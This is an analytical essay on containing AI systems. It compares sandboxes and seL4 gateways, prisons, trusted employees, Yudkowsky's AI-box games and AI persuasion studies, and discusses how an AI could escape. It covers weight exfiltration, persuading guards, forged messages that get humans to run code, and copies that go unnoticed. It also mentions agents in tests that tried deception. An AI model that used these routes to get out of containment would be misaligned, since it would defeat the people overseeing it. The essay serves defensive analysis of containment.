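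While the barriers share a cause of failure, adding a fourth would reduce the risk very little. The operator would do better to spend the money on a different type of processor for one of the existing barriers, or on giving the passwords to different people. Removing the shared cause would bring the risk of all three barriers failing back to one in a million.

All the compartments on the helicopter's mission computer depended on seL4, so a serious flaw in the kernel could have defeated them all. The engineers made the unusual choice to accept this shared dependence because seL4 was the part with the strongest proof. This works well if the proof and its assumptions are sound, but an error there does much more damage than an error in one of several independent barriers.

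### Applying the record to an AI

A typical container for an AI agent is made of ordinary parts, such as Linux, a virtual machine and some network rules. Given the history of these parts, the lack of a reported escape is not enough reason to be confident that a container will hold. Its operators may be relying on a plausible but false assumption, as people did when they assumed that a virtual floppy drive was harmless.

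The helicopter justifies more confidence, but only in systems with a similar design. Engineers could copy that design by treating the AI as Boeing's engineers treated the camera. The AI would run on ordinary, unverified computers, and everything it sent out would have to pass through a small separate computer running seL4, which would forward only short text messages. Nobody would need to verify the AI or the many chips it runs on. The engineers would still have to make sure that the AI's computers had no other connection, and the seL4 computer would not limit how a message affects the person who reads it.

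Such a gateway is realistic for an AI that answers questions. It is much harder to build for a coding agent that downloads software, runs programs and uses the web, because each of these activities adds to the code that must be correct. The developers who most want their AI to do engineers' work will therefore find it hardest to use the best kind of barrier.

Nearly all of this record comes from people attacking systems themselves, before machines could search for flaws at scale. Old software seemed safe partly because few people had the patience to read the dull parts, and AI systems have already started to erode that protection. A correct proof would still hold, but its assumptions might not. The attacks on the helicopter and the DEF CON trial both took place before any AI model could do such work, so a developer who wanted to rely on a similar barrier today would need to repeat the six-week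 attack with its own best model on the red team.

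## Prisons, guards and persuasion

Some people who are optimistic about containing AI base their argument on prisons, which hold human-level agents quite reliably even though nobody has proved that a prison is secure. Prisoners may be cleverer than their guards and often outnumber them, yet most stay inside. Several ordinary guards can hold one brilliant prisoner, and a simple cage can hold a clever occupant because its strength doesn't depend on intelligence.

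The prison comparison supports the builders' argument better than Pinker's appeal to engineers' common sense does, because anyone can check how well prisons have worked. It doesn't support the assumption that a human-level AI is too limited to exploit its environment, because the prisoner in the comparison is as able as the guards.

### How prisoners get out

HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service of England and Wales, sorts incidents by what the prisoner had to overcome. A prison escape means breaching the secure perimeter of a closed prison. Absconding means walking out of an open prison, which has no physical barrier to prevent it. The figures below are for the year to March 2026.

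| How the prisoner got out | What stood in the way | Number | Still at large after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a closed prison | The secure perimeter | 0 | 0 |
| Escape from an escort | Staff guarding a journey, or a visit to a court or hospital | 14 | 4 |
| Absconding from an open prison | No physical barrier | 78 | 30 |
| Failure to return from temporary release | No physical barrier | 51 | 12 |
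| Release in error | Nothing, because the authorities let the prisoner go by mistake | 192 | Not given |

No more than four prisoners have escaped from closed prisons in any year since 2005, out of roughly 80,000, so the annual risk was at most about one in 20,000. Only two prisoners in Category A, the highest security category, have escaped in 29 years. Moving prisoners is riskier, although the contractors who do most of it lost only one prisoner in every 54,000 journeys.

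Other countries' figures look similar. The Singapore Prison Service's *SPS and YRSG Annual Statistics Release for 2025* reports no escapes from custody that year. Correctional Service Canada's *Escapes from Federal Custody* (2025) reports that escapes typically happened at minimum-security sites, soon after the prisoner arrived.

So a well-run barrier can hold able people for decades. But the largest group in the table is prisoners whom the authorities released by mistake, for instance because somebody mislaid a warrant or miscalculated a sentence. They make up 57% of the 335 cases, and the count may still rise, as the previous year's did, from 258 to 312. The set-up error that gave OpenAI's models extra access in the Zero Energy test was a similar mistake. A developer who compares a container to a prison should consider administrative errors as well as the strength of the barrier.

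Many prisoners who could get away don't try. Prisoners went out on temporary licence 404,005 times and failed to return 51 times, or about once in 7,900 releases, although nothing physical made them come back. The prison service chooses whom to let out, so other prisoners might behave worse. But a closed prison's escape record still depends on what its prisoners want as well as on what they can do, and a prison with weak security would have no escapes if nobody tried to leave.

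### What carries over to software

Prisons depend on much more than their walls. A prisoner has only one body, for example, so guards can count heads at night and know that nobody has escaped. An AI system is a set of files, so a copy could be running elsewhere while the original keeps answering questions as usual.

Size is the closest thing a model has to a body that can be confined. If its files fill a terabyte and its operators limit all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, a complete copy takes about 93 days to send. At ten gigabits a second, it takes 13 minutes. Operators can therefore make a model hard to move if they accept a very slow connection.

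Prisons also rely on recapture. Of the 143 people in the table who escaped, absconded or failed to return, 97 were no longer at large after 30 days. A fugitive has a known face, needs food and a bed, and depends on people who may call the police. Escaped software needs computers, whose owners may notice it. METR judged that companies' agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust, which suggests that people could probably still have shut one down in early 2026. But someone who deletes one copy can't be sure it was the only one.

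Punishment gives prisoners a reason not to escape. Suppose a prisoner has six months left to serve and a 68% chance of being recaptured, which would add two years to the sentence. Trying to escape would add an expected 16 months and save at most six, so even a prisoner who has found a gap in the fence would do better to wait. It is much less clear what a developer could threaten or promise a current model. For example, a model that expects its developer to retire it next spring has no release to wait for.

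Finally, guards know how prisoners think, because they are people too, and they can learn from centuries of other people's escapes. Critics of the analogy say that AI containment should be compared with the first prison ever built, which may not have been very good. Defenders reply that engineers can draw on decades of computer security and practise on weaker models. I find both points reasonable, but practice helps only while the next model behaves much like the last one.

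The prison comparison works best for physical confinement. A computer with no outside connection holds a clever program for the same reason that a locked cell holds a clever prisoner, provided nobody carries anything between that computer and others, as people did with the Stuxnet worm.

In the year when nobody broke out of a closed prison in England and Wales, HMPPS recorded 11,916 finds of mobile phones and 26,630 finds of drugs. A prison can tolerate some smuggling because a prisoner with a phone is still in the cell. An unauthorised phone line would be a serious breach for a contained AI, which needs little more than messages to affect the world. Prisons confine bodies well but information much less well, and an AI's operators mainly need to confine information.

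### Employees with keys

An AI at work is more like an employee than a prisoner. A coding agent has passwords, permission to change things, and colleagues who expect it to be there. Employers restrain people in this position by vetting them, limiting their access, logging their activity and threatening prosecution. These measures usually work, but the failures can be very bad.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who specialised in catching spies, sold secrets to Soviet and later Russian intelligence, on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. His job gave him access, so he mostly didn't need to break into anything. At one point the FBI had him study who might be betraying its sources, when he was betraying them himself. He also searched the bureau's computer system for signs that he was under suspicion, and the bureau rarely checked who was searching for what. The FBI identified him only after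 buying his file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

Known cases like this are rare. A study for the US Defense Department counted about 200 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, or roughly three a year. About four million people have been eligible for US security clearances in recent years, so the known rate is about one in a million per year. The true rate must be higher, since any such count would have missed Hanssen for 22 years. But even if the authorities catch only one spy in ten, betrayal on this scale is very unusual. Lesser abuses, such as snooping in customers' records, are surely more common, and employers often deal with them quietly.

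The rarity is due to motive rather than inability. A large share of those four million people could copy a secret and sell it, but they are loyal, or frightened, or have no reason to. Trusted employees are therefore evidence that an organisation can rely on human-level agents who *could* do serious harm, if it has good grounds for trusting their motives. They don't support the assumption that an AI couldn't do such harm.

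Employees also differ from one another, so if one is a spy, the rest probably aren't. But if a company runs thousands of copies of one model, a bad disposition could appear in all of them at once. For the same reason, requiring two parties to approve a dangerous action gives little protection if both are copies of the same model.

Some of the usual safeguards work better on software than on people. A company can log everything an AI agent does, while employees might object to such monitoring. It can also give the agent only the permissions a task requires and withdraw them an hour later. But logs help little unless somebody reads them, as the Hanssen case illustrates.

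### The AI-box games

Whatever barriers surround an AI, some person usually has the authority to open them, and the AI might talk that person into it.

In 2002 Yudkowsky began playing a game to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. He played an AI confined to a computer, someone else played its gatekeeper, and they typed messages to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't let him out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the March game and $20 in the July game. Both gatekeepers let him out.

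After the second game, Yudkowsky published a full set of rules and said he had followed the AI's side of them in both games. The AI player may not offer real-world rewards, such as money. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but has to keep talking until the time is up.

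People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that he played three more games on these terms, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

Yudkowsky was arguing about superhuman AI, but he is human, so the games are more direct evidence about a human-level persuader. How much they prove depends on the claim. He wrote in July 2002 that the point was to refute people who said they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say to persuade them. A single win is decent evidence against that kind of confidence.

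The games are very weak evidence about how often a gatekeeper would give in. Three wins in five games is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and that calculation treats the gatekeepers as a random sample, when they were volunteers interested enough in the question to spend an evening on it. The results are also too few to show that money made the later gatekeepers harder to persuade. The AI player won both low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes games, but if the stakes made no difference, three wins spread at random over five games would still include both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

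Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, because he didn't want readers to say that they wouldn't have been convinced. His worry about hindsight is sensible, but the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether his arguments would work outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper might release a pretend AI to make the public take real ones more seriously, and a real AI couldn't use that argument. Yudkowsky says he used no clever trick and bribed nobody, and he fairly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

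Yudkowsky's rules made persuasion harder in some ways than it would be in real containment, and easier in others. A real AI could lie about what a command does, or offer something of real value, such as a promising drug. But a real guard could end the conversation or ask a colleague, and might lack the authority to open the container alone. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had to keep listening and had sole power over the decision.

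### Measured persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, with nearly 19,000 text conversations and 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved ratings about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The most persuasive human group, elite debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them, moved ratings about 10 points more than the neutral chat.

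In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An operator could impose the same limits on a contained system, but the system would still argue about as well as an elite debater.

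Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A guard therefore shouldn't count on sensing when an AI is lying.

Most of the effect on attitudes had faded by the time the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This may be reassuring about elections, but not about guards, because persuading a guard briefly can be enough for an escape.

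Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect when the persuasion was covert. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used as an everyday assistant. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation.

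Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Velez and colleagues changed the chatbot's home page and news digest to encourage conversations about the economy, but 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. On the study's broader measure of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If all of it came from the 60% who had such a conversation, the effect on them was about 0.057, a sixth of the 0.36 from an open conversation. The chatbot made its remarks in passing, at most once a session, and such remarks seem to persuade people far less than a sustained argument.

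A guard's position differs from that of either group. An AI agent that needs permission for something can raise the subject of access naturally, so it wouldn't have to wait weeks for an opening. But the open conversations worked on people whom the researchers had paid to take part, while a guard can walk away. An AI that argues for its own release also gives the guard a good reason to call someone.

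Neither experiment measured whether a trained guard would break a rule. Participants didn't have to break a promise or risk their jobs to change their minds about a policy, and nobody had trained them to expect pressure. The donations cost them at most £1. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it. That is impressive, but supporting a proposal in a survey is much easier than unlocking something your employer has told you to keep locked.

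A guard who intends to follow the rules may still open the container if they believe a forged message from a manager. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents tried this kind of deception to get a human to run malicious code. Yudkowsky's rules excluded such deception, and the two persuasion experiments didn't test it.

A developer could test directly whether a model can persuade its guards by putting trained operators on shift with a capable model, giving them a clear rule and a real penalty for breaking it, and counting how many broke it. If 300 operators took part and none broke the rule, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such operators would break it under the same conditions. For a model that talks to thousands of employees, even 1% would be far too many if any one of them could release it. Requiring several people to agree to a release, including some who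 never talk to the model, would reduce the risk more than finding guards who are slightly harder to persuade.
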